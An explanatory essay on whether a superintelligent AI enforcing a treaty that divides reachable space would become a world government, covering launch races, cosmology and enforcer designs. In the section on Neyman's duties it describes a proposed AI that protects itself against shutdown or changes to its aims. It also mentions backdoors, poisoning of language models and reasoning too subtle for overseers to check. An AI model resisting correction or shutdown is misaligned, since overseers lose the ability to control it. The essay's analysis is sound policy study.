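# Would an AI that enforces a treaty dividing space become a world government?

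## Dividing space by treaty, and the AI that would enforce it

A division treaty for space would be an agreement, made before large-scale settlement begins, on who may use which parts of it. In the simplest case, two powers, such as the United States and China, agree that each gets half of the galaxies that spacecraft from Earth could ever reach. Because neither trusts the other not to launch first, a few writers on the long-term future have proposed that a superintelligent AI enforce the treaty. An AI able to stop a great power from launching spacecraft could probably stop it from doing many other things too, so it might end up ruling the powers that built it and everyone else.

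Neither such a treaty nor such an AI exists. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2017; first published 2014) defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms humans "in virtually all domains of interest". This breadth matters for a treaty because an AI that designed spacecraft better than any engineer but could not detect lies would be poor at enforcing an agreement between rivals.

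The territory a treaty would divide is vast but finite. Because space is expanding at an accelerating rate, even light that leaves Earth today will never reach places beyond a certain distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, put that limit at 16.5 billion light-years and named everything inside it the affectable universe. It holds less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can now observe, and that share is shrinking. These figures depend on the standard model of cosmology, which Ord regards as well supported but not settled.

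People would not have to make the journey themselves. The usual proposal is to send a probe that can build a settlement, and more probes, from material at its destination. Writers often call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied how a machine could copy itself. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argued that humanity could probably start settling other galaxies in the foreseeable future, given better automation. Humanity would surround a star with energy collectors (a Dyson sphere), design the probes and launch them. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* repeats Frank Tipler's 1980 estimate that self-copying probes could search the whole Milky Way in 4 million to 300 million years, depending on their speed. The cargo could be small. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*,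 cites estimates that a human brain holds perhaps hundreds of terabytes of information and that a gram of DNA can store hundreds of petabytes. On those numbers, one gram could carry the contents of roughly a thousand brains.

Such machines might not get far. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) compares them to living species, which face repeated hazards as they spread and fall well short of exponential growth. That argument lowers the odds that any given probe succeeds, but one could still succeed, and a treaty has to account for that possibility.

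### Why a promise about distant galaxies is hard to trust

In the two-power case, each side promises to launch nothing before the agreed date and to keep its probes, and any probes those probes build, out of the other side's half.

The promise about launch dates resembles arms control, and a plan for controlling AI offers a useful comparison. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario from a nonprofit research group, the United States and China agree to slow AI development although neither trusts the other. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that anyone who hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive lead. The agreement can survive some cheating because small-scale cheating produces an advantage only slowly.

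Self-copying probes take away much of that cushion. A launch programme of the size Armstrong and Sandberg describe would be hard to hide, since it draws on the output of a star, but a single early probe might escape notice and multiply once it arrives. The research organisation Forethought, in *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), warns that a settlement with a head start may be able to outrun or overpower an enforcer that sets out later. Even a power that would much rather take its half of space than race for more therefore has a reason to launch if it expects the other to do so.

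What the probes do after they arrive is harder still to check. Light from the Andromeda galaxy takes more than two million years to reach Earth. Over much larger distances the expansion of space eventually cuts off contact altogether, and Olson worked out how much conversation remains possible before that happens. The calculation treats the farthest distance that light leaving now can cover, here 16.6 billion light-years, as a budget. A probe that travels a distance R, at a fraction v of the speed of light, uses up R/v of the budget, because light could have covered that much ground in the meantime. Each later message between the colony and home uses up another R. The number of messages n that a colony can ever exchange with home then follows from

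R/v + nR = 16.6 billion light-years.

For the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away, n is about 70, counting messages in both directions over all future time. Farther out, n drops below one, and a colony there can never report home. If settlement spreads at a fraction v of the speed of light, at least one message can get home from 1/(1 + v)³ of the settled volume. That share is one half when v is about 0.26, and it falls towards one eighth as v approaches 1.

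So if probes of Chinese descent took over galaxies on the American side in that outer region, nobody in the Milky Way would ever learn of it. Nearby American colonies might, but they could not call home for help. The problem is milder within the Local Group, which consists of the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies that gravity holds together. Messages can go back and forth there indefinitely, though slowly.

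Long delays alone make promises much less reliable. Where there is no police force, people often keep their word because they expect to deal with each other again and would lose future cooperation if they cheated. Forethought imagines a trade between Earl, on Earth, and Andy, in Andromeda, in which each spends resources on something the other values. If Andy cheats, Earl keeps spending his share for two million years before he finds out. Conquest would also be hard to punish. Neighbouring galaxies might take millions of years to hear of an attack and prepare a response, and each would have good reason to strengthen its own defences and leave the punishing to others. Forethought also cites Kevin Kohler's observation that historical empires held together with delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a nineteenth-century ship took from England to Australia. How quickly cohesion decays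 beyond that is unknown, but better administration would not close the gap between three months and two million years.

A threat to retaliate from home is therefore a weak deterrent. Whatever makes the parties comply with a treaty dividing space has to act before launch or already be present where a breach occurs.

### Existing law and the three proposals

Present law provides no ready-made basis for such a division. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, in force since October 1967, bars states from appropriating any part of outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claiming sovereignty, using or occupying it, or any other means. *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, a summary by the UN's space office (UNOOSA), lists this ban among the basic principles of space law, along with the freedom of all states to explore and use space.

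Two governments that awarded each other half of the reachable galaxies as national territory would violate Article II of the Outer Space Treaty. To avoid this, they would have to amend the treaty, leave it, or describe their shares as something other than territory. A similar dispute already exists on a far smaller scale. Signatories of the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles for activity in space, hold that extracting resources from a celestial body is not in itself appropriation. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, finds that reading hard to reconcile with Article II and notes that China and Russia have declined to join. Some people who work on long-term risks want to settle such matters early. *Space governance*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists allocating property in advance among the promising ways to avoid the worst outcomes in space.

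The proposals for an AI enforcer are recent. In July 2025, Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggested that the leading powers build an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with the narrow job of keeping world peace. The name comes from Robert Nozick's night-watchman state, a government that protects people against violence and theft and does little else. After writing the piece, Neyman learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been thinking about a very similar idea, under nearly the same name, in 2022. The AI Futures Project published its scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026 and calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, governments hold back superintelligence until 2040, though it could otherwise have arrived in 2030. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists the scenario's authors as Thomas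 Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that recommending a good course was worthwhile even if the audience would probably not listen. Forethought's piece, published on 26 August 2026, develops a remark in the Plan A supplement on space governance into a scheme that would put an enforcer aboard every probe leaving the solar system.

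Each of these differs somewhat from the two-power bargain. Neyman's night watchman would block large claims to space for now and open parts of it later, by a procedure Neyman doesn't specify. Plan A discusses dividing the galaxies, but only in an epilogue and the supplement. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team kept the subject out of the main text because it feared that policymakers in Washington would balk at auctions of galaxies. A critic's reply, *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, describes claims that their holders could sell, and an option to release them in stages: a tenth of the resources at once, another tenth after a century, and another after a millennium. Forethought leaves the method of division open and focuses on ensuring that whatever rules people choose are kept.

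### Singleton, hegemon and world government

Much of the argument about such enforcers relies on the term "singleton", which Bostrom coined. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside. It could also exert effective control over major features of its domain. Bostrom's examples of these features are taxation and territorial allocation, and the latter is the whole purpose of a division treaty.

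The definition allows almost any form of rule. A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. It could also be a friendly superintelligent machine, if nothing else were strong enough to threaten it or thwart its plans, or a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world. Bostrom even allows for singletons without a central office, which might arise if all advanced cultures converged on the same values, or if a moral code spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another. A singleton could contain people with very different aims, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might be almost unnoticeable in daily life, as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions". All these forms could solve global coordination problems, and Bostrom counts a race to colonise space as one of those problems.

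Whether something counts as a singleton also depends on who else is within reach. Bostrom points out that a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were close enough to challenge it, and that many singletons could exist at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. Ord estimates that the expansion of space will isolate every group of galaxies from its neighbours in about 150 billion years. After that, no agency could give orders beyond its own group.

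A hegemon is much stronger than any other actor but may still lack full control or permanence. The United States was a hegemon in the 1990s, yet it could not keep India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. Forethought's essay *How to make the future better* treats hegemony as still dangerous, because even a democratic country might turn autocratic once its economy and army no longer needed human labour.

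"World government" ordinarily means a political institution with authority over everyone on Earth. Bostrom classes it as one type of singleton among many, but a world parliament whose orders the great powers ignored would be a government in name only and not a singleton. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the reverse case, in which a project has the power without the title. The first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches humans across the board, could become a "de facto world government" if its systems improved fast enough, without anyone having set out to found one.

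The AI would become a world government through a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else completely. Forethought's examples of what a project with such a lead might do include disarming all other military powers without bloodshed, and seizing the resources of space while blocking anyone else from following. The power to destroy is not enough, since two nuclear-armed states may each be able to ruin the other without being able to rule it. The capability required also changes over time. According to the reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The holder of such an advantage could form a singleton, or could give the power away, for example by publishing the AI models for anyone to use. In its scheme for probes, Forethought applies the phrase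 on a smaller scale, with the enforcer keeping a decisive strategic advantage over the single colony that its probe had founded.

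## What a race to launch could cost

The power whose probes reach a galaxy first may be able to keep it. One reason, according to *Space races* (Sandberg 2018), is that a settlement that can turn matter into energy can threaten to burn its own resources rather than surrender them. An invader would then spend resources on a long voyage and gain none, so invasion would make sense only for someone who wanted something else.

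Whoever arrives first also has more time to build defences. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model of industry in our own solar system, machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, take the planet apart and surround the Sun with energy collectors in about 31 years. If a probe could do the same at its destination, a lead of a few decades would give it the energy output of an entire star to defend itself with when its rival arrived. Nobody has tested any of this, and an attacker might find a weapon that needs few resources and that these arguments don't account for. But if defenders have such an advantage, latecomers will get only what earlier arrivals haven't taken.

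### The race as a game

Suppose two powers, A and B, can each either wait for an agreed division or launch early, and that all of reachable space is worth 100 points. If both wait, each gets half. If only one launches early, it takes most of space but destroys some of the value by rushing. If both launch early, they share whatever value is left. The numbers are illustrative, and A's score is listed first.

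| | B waits | B launches early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50, 50 | 10, 80 |
| **A launches early** | 80, 10 | 40, 40 |

A scores higher by launching early, whatever B does. It gets 80 instead of 50 if B waits, and 40 instead of 10 if B launches. B faces the same choice, so both launch and get 40, although each would have got 50 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

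The problem changes if a lone launcher would score only 45, perhaps because it cares much less about a second half of the universe than about the first. Each power would then wait if it were more than about 86% sure that the other would wait, and launch if it were less sure. Good evidence that nobody is preparing to launch could therefore keep the peace. In the original game that evidence would not be enough, because each power would gain by launching even if it knew that the other was waiting.

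Armstrong and Sandberg describe alien civilisations reasoning in a similar way. Each might be content to leave the universe unsettled, yet fear that another will seize galaxies and use them against it. Each also knows that its own defensive launch would look like an attack. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that, because launching takes so few resources, each civilisation reduces its risk by going first. Human rivals are in a better position because they can talk to each other, inspect launch sites and bargain over shares.

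The payoff table also assumes that the first to launch will be the first to arrive, which may be wrong. Sandberg works out when a later but faster probe wins. If one probe leaves now at speed v₁, and another leaves after a delay d at a higher speed v₂, the second reaches a target at distance L first when

L/v₁ − L/v₂ > d.

A probe travelling a billion light-years at close to the speed of light can make up for launching a year late by going one part in a billion faster. A power whose technology is still improving therefore has a selfish reason to wait.

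Gathering resources on the way can also beat an early start. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light-years away at 0.83 of light speed and arrives after 240 years. Its weaker rival can reach only 0.55 of light speed, so the direct trip would take 361 years. But if the rival first settles nearby stars and uses their resources to launch a faster probe, it can arrive after 214 years.

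Once technology stops improving, however, the side with more resources can reach every target first, provided it can see what the other is doing. The weaker side then has the most to gain from launching early and in secret. A guaranteed share of space would remove part of that motive, which is one argument for agreeing on how to divide space while both sides still expect to do well.

### How much a race would burn

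In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) models space colonization as a competition that consumes much of what the colonists reach. Hanson treats stars as oases in a desert. A probe, or "seed", lands at an oasis and founds a colony, which grows and then spends its resources on launching more seeds. He assumes that the first seed to land keeps the oasis, because he doubts that anyone could enforce property rights ahead of a frontier moving at a large fraction of light speed.

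Suppose a colony launches N seeds, and on average one in A survives the journey. Each colony at the empty frontier then founds N/A new colonies on average. If N/A is greater than one, some colonists can launch a little sooner or aim a little farther, accept fewer successors, and pull ahead of everyone else. Their descendants become the new frontier and can do the same. The process settles only when N/A equals one. Colonies may then grow enormously and launch huge numbers of seeds, but on average only one seed from each colony survives to found another.

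Colonists who prefer to stay and build something lasting fall behind, so those who care most about staying in front end up controlling the frontier. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Even in this model, much would remain, because resources that cannot support rapid growth, perhaps including most starlight, would be of little use to colonists in a hurry.

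The result depends on many generations of colonies, with varied values and the freedom to act on them. Hanson lists property rights, other coordination between colonies, and slower waves of later settlers among the topics that need more work. In a later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he argues that how our descendants treat the frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. In the two cases of the 1998 model that Hanson could solve, competing colonists do best to stay at home until growth there begins to slow, rather than launch as early as possible.

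Armstrong and Sandberg challenge the assumption that colonisation would take many generations. They argue that a probe can reach a distant galaxy almost as easily as a near one, because the main difference is a longer period of coasting. A civilisation could therefore aim at every reachable galaxy from the start, and its probes could colonise nearly all the stars after two or three rounds of copying. Selection would then have little time to favour wasteful colonists.

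They also estimate how much energy such a launch would take. They assume collectors turn a third of the Sun's output into usable energy and the launchers are 50% efficient. Their preferred replicator, the part of the probe that copies itself, weighs 30 grams. They chose this figure partly by comparison with an acorn, which weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak. Their upper limit is a 500-ton design based on engineering studies from around 1980.

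| Rocket used for braking | Speed (fraction of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram replicators | Launch time, 500-ton replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5 | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 0.8 | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 0.99 | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The antimatter launch takes less time than the fusion launch because its probes are far lighter. All these designs are speculative, and Armstrong and Sandberg identify dust as one of the weakest points. If space between the galaxies contained ten times as many large dust grains as they assume, probes would have trouble getting beyond the Local Group.

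Two racers would want to go faster than a civilisation with no rival. At speed v, a probe's kinetic energy is γ − 1 times the energy contained in its mass, where

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light. At 0.99 of light speed, γ − 1 is about 6.1. At 0.999 it is about 21.4. A racer who chooses the higher speed pays 3.5 times the energy to cross a million light-years about 9,100 years sooner. Going up again to 0.9999 multiplies the energy by another 3.3 and saves only 900 years. If the rival makes the same choice, neither gains on the other, and both have paid heavily to shorten a million-year journey by about 1%.

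Some of that energy would be worth using even without a rival. Ord shows that the distance a civilisation can reach is proportional to the speed its probes can sustain, so raising that speed from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light would add nearly 3% to the reachable volume.

The energy comparison leaves out braking, losses on the way and the expansion of space. In Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter design, a 30-gram replicator needs a launch mass of 3.2 kilograms to stop from 0.99 of light speed. The same rocket equation gives about 24 kilograms at 0.999, so the faster probe needs about 27 times as much energy, compared with 3.5 times without braking. A magnetic sail that slowed the probe by pushing against the target galaxy's magnetic field could avoid much of that increase.

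Losses matter most on the longest journeys. At 0.99 of light speed, Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 probes must set out for one to survive the dust and reach the farthest galaxies. At 0.999, smaller and more common grains can destroy a probe, and their formula gives roughly 17,000 probes. Thicker shielding would probably take fewer resources than so many spares.

The expansion of the universe hardly affects a trip of a million light-years inside the Local Group. Over billions of light-years, it slows a coasting probe, which reduces the fuel needed for braking but also shortens the probe's reach. According to Sandberg, a probe launched at half the speed of light could travel 86% farther if it stopped every billion years to get back up to speed.

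Even with the extra fuel and the 17,000 spares, launching the light probes towards every reachable galaxy at 99.9% of light speed would use only a few years of the Sun's output, and the Sun will shine for billions of years more. This supports Sandberg's conclusion that large-scale space settlement need not waste a significant share of space's resources.

Sandberg makes an exception for rivals who have both reached the highest practical speed. Each extra probe then adds another chance of winning, and neither rival has an obvious point at which to stop. Conflict could also push powers into using resources too early. Sandberg suggests this could reduce what those resources achieve by a factor of 10³⁰, a figure that rests on a disputed argument that computation will need far less energy once the universe has cooled.

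Forethought lists wasteful racing among the main dangers of unregulated settlement but says it is unclear how much would be wasted. It doubts that anyone could quickly harvest most of a star's energy to speed up probes. It warns that, in the worst case, racing could destroy much of the value of space and favour "locust" values, whose holders want only to acquire and consume. That outcome seems to require something like Hanson's long chain of colonies rather than a single burst of launches from the solar system.

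### What waiting costs

If both powers waited, they would lose very little. Ord estimates that the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in five billion each year. That is about three galaxies a year. Over a century of negotiations, they would lose around 300 of some 20 billion reachable galaxies.

| Delay before launch | Share of today's reachable galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
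| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |

These percentages are nearly the same for any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. Ord concludes that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success, or the quality of what people built in each galaxy, by even one part in five billion.

The loss looks very different when counted in potential lives. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies around our own, and assumes it contains 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion biological humans, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If people could run as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

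Bostrom nevertheless argues for safety over speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything we do now is likely to change the date of settlement by only years or decades. A disaster that prevented settlement would therefore do far more harm than a delay. Bostrom calculates that, for someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing, reducing the risk of such a disaster by one percentage point would justify waiting more than 10 million years.

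People who care mainly about those already alive may be less patient. Bostrom points out that they must weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that people will die of old age before the benefits arrive. A ruler who hoped to see other stars in person might likewise regard even a century's delay as a large loss.

The more serious difficulty for a treaty is that neither power can safely wait alone. By Ord's figures, the two would together lose three galaxies if both waited a year, so they have plenty of time to negotiate. But a power that waits while its rival launches could lose nearly everything outside its existing territory.

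### Disasters and suffering

Forethought also lists two dangers that could arise even if nobody raced. One is a physical disaster that spreads. Some physicists think that empty space may be only temporarily stable. If so, a sufficiently powerful experiment or weapon might trigger "false vacuum decay", in which a bubble expands at the speed of light and destroys all the matter it meets. Nobody knows whether anyone could do this, and Forethought hopes that the laws of physics rule it out. If they do not, one reckless settlement could destroy every other settlement within the bubble's reach, and no one could punish it afterwards.

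The other danger is that a cruel or misguided civilisation could create suffering many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming. If space is defence-dominant, its neighbours might know what was happening and still be unable to stop it, because the advantage that protects peaceful settlements from conquest would also protect this civilisation.

Forethought argues that with so many star systems, each slowly drifting away from the culture that founded it, some would almost certainly go wrong. Sandberg puts the number of stars in the reachable universe at about 10²². If each had one chance in 10²⁰ of producing a disaster, about a hundred would. The argument is strong for suffering, since cruelty requires no new physics. It is weaker for vacuum decay, because if physics forbids the process, no number of attempts could cause it.

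A treaty that only divided space would not stop the owner of a galaxy from triggering a disaster or torturing its inhabitants, since neither requires crossing a boundary. To prevent these harms, an AI enforcer would have to watch what people do inside their own territory, which is a much broader remit than stopping unauthorised launches.

### The resources closer to home

A power might be able to dominate Earth without leaving the solar system. *How to make the future better* gives two reasons why space governance could be important, and the first is that someone might seize unowned resources within the solar system. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) warn that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could make its dominance permanent by taking resources that nobody yet uses. For example, it could build a huge solar farm in space,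 which rivals would find hard to remove even if its legal status were doubtful. They calculate that capturing 0.1% of the Sun's output, and turning a tenth of that into useful work, would increase humanity's energy use more than a billionfold.

A short delay could be decisive. In Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury model, the first collectors power the mining that provides material for more collectors, so most of the mining takes place in the last 4 of the 31 years. A rival who began a few years late would still have most of its mining to do when the leader finished. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if the growth rate keeps rising, a small early lead becomes proportionally larger even when everyone follows the same path.

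However, the leader might not need space. A country able to build self-expanding industry on Mercury could probably build it on Earth first, and might be dominant before its first collector reached orbit. In that case, the contest over AI and factories on Earth would matter more than any rule about the solar system.

If defence is dominant, meaning that holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it, a poorer country could stay independent next to an immensely richer one, and an early seizure of asteroids or sunlight would threaten it less. But this protection may be much weaker within the solar system than between galaxies. Distance makes an attack on another galaxy slow and resource-intensive, whereas collectors around the Sun would be close to Earth, and enough of them in the right place could shade it. A treaty that divided distant galaxies but ignored the solar system would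 leave countries competing over the region most likely to determine who could enforce any agreement.

A race might also end without a single winner. Armstrong and Sandberg describe how dissidents or persecuted groups could flee towards the edge of the reachable universe so fast that no pursuer would ever catch them. To prevent this, a dominant group would have to get there first and station "police probes" across most of the universe. If it failed, many independent powers could survive, and Ord notes that any one disaster would be much less likely to destroy a civilisation spread over many independent settlements. People who fear one permanent ruler more than they fear waste therefore have a reason to accept some of the losses from a race rather than build an enforcer.

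## What the enforcer would have to be able to do

An enforcer would have to detect a forbidden launch, stop it, and stay stronger than any AI that a signatory (a state, company or other party to the treaty) might build to resist the enforcer. It would also have to survive sabotage and settle disputes about what the treaty means. All of this is easier while everyone still lives around one star, because light takes only about four hours to get from Earth to Neptune.

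### Neyman's list of duties

Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes in detail seven duties for an enforcer AI. Only one concerns claims to space, because Neyman imagines the AI as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China that averts a race to superintelligence.

| Duty | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Keep the peace | Stop invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, but leave small crimes to national governments |
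| Watch for threats | Observe the world closely enough to keep the peace, with as little intrusion as possible |
| Prevent rival superintelligences | Block training runs that might produce one, or audit the AI to make sure it will not interfere |
| Protect itself | Stop anyone from shutting it down or changing its aims, except by a procedure agreed in advance |
| Block premature claims to space | Stop a country from sending probes to take a large part of the reachable universe |
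| Prevent other kinds of lock-in | Stop changes that would be nearly impossible to undo, such as a dictatorship enforced by AI |
| Prevent underhanded bargaining | Stop states from using extortion in negotiations |

The duty to block premature claims could conflict with a division treaty. Neyman imagines that in 1700 England traded its parts of Canada to the other major powers for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. Neyman would consider that bargain illegitimate today, because the powers of 1700 did not speak for later generations and did not understand how much they were giving away. Both objections apply to a deal in which Washington and Beijing split the reachable galaxies. An AI built to Neyman's specification might therefore have to block launches that the division treaty allowed. The signatories would need to give it the narrower duty of stopping launches that break their agreement.

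One reader of Neyman's essay replied that the world would by now have ignored England's claim. Spain and Portugal often renegotiated the Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided newly discovered lands between them, and other countries almost completely ignored it. They could do so because nobody was strong enough to stop them, but a superintelligent enforcer might be.

Another reader asked what would happen when negotiations failed. Today, countries can go to war as a last resort. If the enforcer bans war, each country's bargaining position depends on what it gets without a deal. On Earth, that fallback could be existing property rights. Unclaimed galaxies have none, so the signatories would have to choose a fallback before they switched the enforcer on, and any choice would favour some of them.

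### Before launch: noticing and stopping it

The probe itself could be easy to hide. Armstrong and Sandberg allow 5 kilograms for a probe that carries a 30-gram replicator and an antimatter rocket for braking. The launcher would be much harder to hide. Bringing 5 kilograms to 0.99 of light speed takes 2.7 × 10¹⁸ joules, and a launcher that is 50% efficient would use twice that, or about three days' worth of humanity's present energy use. At a steady acceleration a, the probe gets up to speed over a distance of

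(γ − 1)c²/a,

where γ − 1 is about 6.1, as before. Even at a million times Earth's gravity, that comes to 56 million kilometres, roughly the distance from the Sun to Mercury. The launch would last about 3.6 minutes and draw more than a thousand times as much power as humanity uses now. Lasers could replace a launch track of that length, but the beam would still have to push the probe over the same distance.

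Such a launch would stand out today, but it might not once collectors surrounded the Sun, because a signatory with a billionth of the collectors' output could supply the energy in under a minute. The enforcer would then have to watch launchers and lasers directly, since a single launch would barely show in anyone's total energy use.

Forethought suggests that probes pose no threat if they are very slow or cannot copy themselves. Exempting slow probes seems risky, because a slow machine that could copy itself might settle on a distant comet, build a launcher there and send out a much faster probe. The enforcer would therefore have to inspect self-copying machines of any speed. It would also have to be in place before anyone could build a probe that could win a race, and Forethought says nobody yet knows what capabilities that would take.

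An enforcer that missed a launch might still be able to catch the probe. A pursuer launched a year later at 0.999 of light speed would catch a probe travelling at 0.99 after about 110 light-years. But the enforcer would have to know where the probe was going, or send pursuers to every possible destination. No pursuer could catch a probe already travelling at the highest practical speed.

To stop a launch in progress, the enforcer would need machines at or near every possible launch site, with authority to act without waiting for instructions. In Neyman's example of a Russian plan to invade Poland, the AI might tell Russia that the invasion could not succeed and, if Russia went ahead, destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. The enforcer could treat a launcher in the same way, but it would have very little time. Light from Mercury takes at least four minutes to reach Earth, so an enforcer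 on Earth would see the start of a 3.6-minute launch there only after the probe had finished accelerating.

Neyman also considers an AI that relies on diplomacy because countries will not give it the resources to use force. It could still warn the other signatories of a violation, and they could threaten to launch their own probes in response. The threat might work while the signatories were about equally strong, but it would do little to deter one that had become much stronger than the rest.

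### Staying stronger and surviving attack

Neyman regards other superintelligences as the biggest threat to the enforcer's ability to keep the peace. If the enforcer never improved, it would have to keep every other AI less capable than itself forever, or lose control when one overtook it. Countries that wanted more powerful AI would resent being held back and could build one that overtook the enforcer. Neyman therefore proposes that the enforcer improve itself, or build stronger versions with the same aims, so that it can safely allow others to build more capable systems. It might pay for this by doing business in the ordinary economy.

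Each improvement would make the enforcer harder to check. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article about AI agents that refuse to break a designated treaty, warns that a system with enough legal skill could justify its actions so cleverly that nobody would notice the flaw in its reasoning. The signatories would have to trust that each new version had kept the aims of the previous one, even though they understood the new version less well.

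To stay ahead of the signatories, the enforcer would have to own some of the growing industry or limit what others could build. In Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury model, the area of solar collectors doubles about every seven months on average. A signatory whose industry grew at that rate would multiply it a thousandfold in under six years. It would soon outmatch an enforcer with a fixed stock of machines, however intelligent the enforcer was.

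A signatory that planned to cheat might start by disabling the enforcer, so the enforcer would need its own computers and power supply, backups in several places, and the ability to repair itself. Neyman would let the major powers amend its duties or retire it, but only by consensus. The conditions for doing so should not name the United States or China, which might no longer be important a century later. Before switching it on, the powers would have to verify that its developers had trained it on the agreed rules and that nobody had planted a backdoor (a hidden way to control it). Neyman thinks they might realistically achieve about half of the ideal level of trust.

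If these protections were too weak, the first successful saboteur could end the treaty, but if they were very strong, a signatory that found a serious mistake in the rules could not correct it without its rivals' agreement.

### Deciding what the treaty means

No treaty can anticipate every case. Suppose one signatory owned the Milky Way and the other Andromeda. The two galaxies may merge in several billion years, and the treaty might not specify who would then own which stars. Long before then, the signatories might disagree about whether a telescope that can build its own spare parts counts as a probe.

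To interpret the treaty, the enforcer could start from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires reading a treaty in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of its words in their context and in light of its purpose. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that several readings may be defensible but favour different parties. A state will probably want its own AI agents to prefer the reading that suits it. An enforcer shared by rivals could not do that for all of them, so they would have to agree in advance on how it should choose between defensible readings.

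Signatories might also tamper with the evidence. Interpreters are supposed to consider how the parties have applied a treaty, so a state could flood the internet with false accounts of what the parties did. The article describes the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. An enforcer that accepted only authenticated records would be harder to mislead.

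Someone would still have to decide the hard cases. Neyman suggests that the AI could simulate a chosen panel of people and follow the agreement they would reach. It could also work out a fair bargain, weighted by each country's power. *Treaty-Following AI* favours a tribunal like the one that interprets the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases, and the AI could learn from its decisions.

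A tribunal would leave the last word with people, but it could not hold a hearing during a launch that lasted less than four minutes. The enforcer would have to act on its own interpretation of the treaty and let the tribunal review the decision later. If in doubt, it would have good reason to stop the launch, because a signatory can rebuild a launcher but nobody can bring back a probe that does not respond to a recall order. Its interpretations in urgent cases would therefore tend to be strict.

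### After launch: an enforcer in every colony

Suppose a signatory seizes a star system in Andromeda that belongs to its rival. Andromeda is 2.5 million light-years away, so people on Earth see the seizure 2.5 million years later. If they respond at once, even a radio message takes another 2.5 million years to get there. At a distance D, a force that travels at speed v arrives no sooner than

D/c + D/v

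after the breach. At 0.99 of light speed, that is just over 5 million years. Andromeda is less than a tenth as wide as it is distant, so the offender would have had plenty of time to settle the whole galaxy.

Delay would make a central enforcer ineffective even within the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light-years across. If a rogue colony could surround its star with collectors in 31 years, as in the Mercury model, a force from Earth could arrive in time only if the colony was within about 15 light-years.

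Jordan Stone, in *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* (2026), considers limiting how much any civilisation in space may own. Only the enforcer could legally own enough to defeat a civilisation that broke the limit. But the enforcer would have to spread out its forces to respond quickly while keeping enough of them together to win. Several civilisations might also pool their resources, and Stone thinks the enforcer would probably have to oversee their communications with each other to prevent this.

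Forethought proposes to put the enforcer in each colony from the start:

1. People decide on the enforcer's design and rules before any dangerous probe leaves the solar system. This might mean delaying settlement until technology is close to its limits and the dangers are better known.
2. Every probe carries a copy of the enforcer.
3. At the destination, the copy keeps a decisive strategic advantage over the colony. It may have to monitor the growth of industry and make sure that any new superintelligence either shares its aims or cannot interfere.
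4. The copy lets no probe leave without another copy on board, and it stops launches that break rules against wasteful racing.
5. It prevents other prohibited activities but otherwise lets the colonists govern themselves.
6. Legitimate authorities send rule changes, and warnings about newly discovered dangers, to every copy.

Colonies could also ask their copies to enforce contracts between them, and the copies might collect taxes for shared projects.

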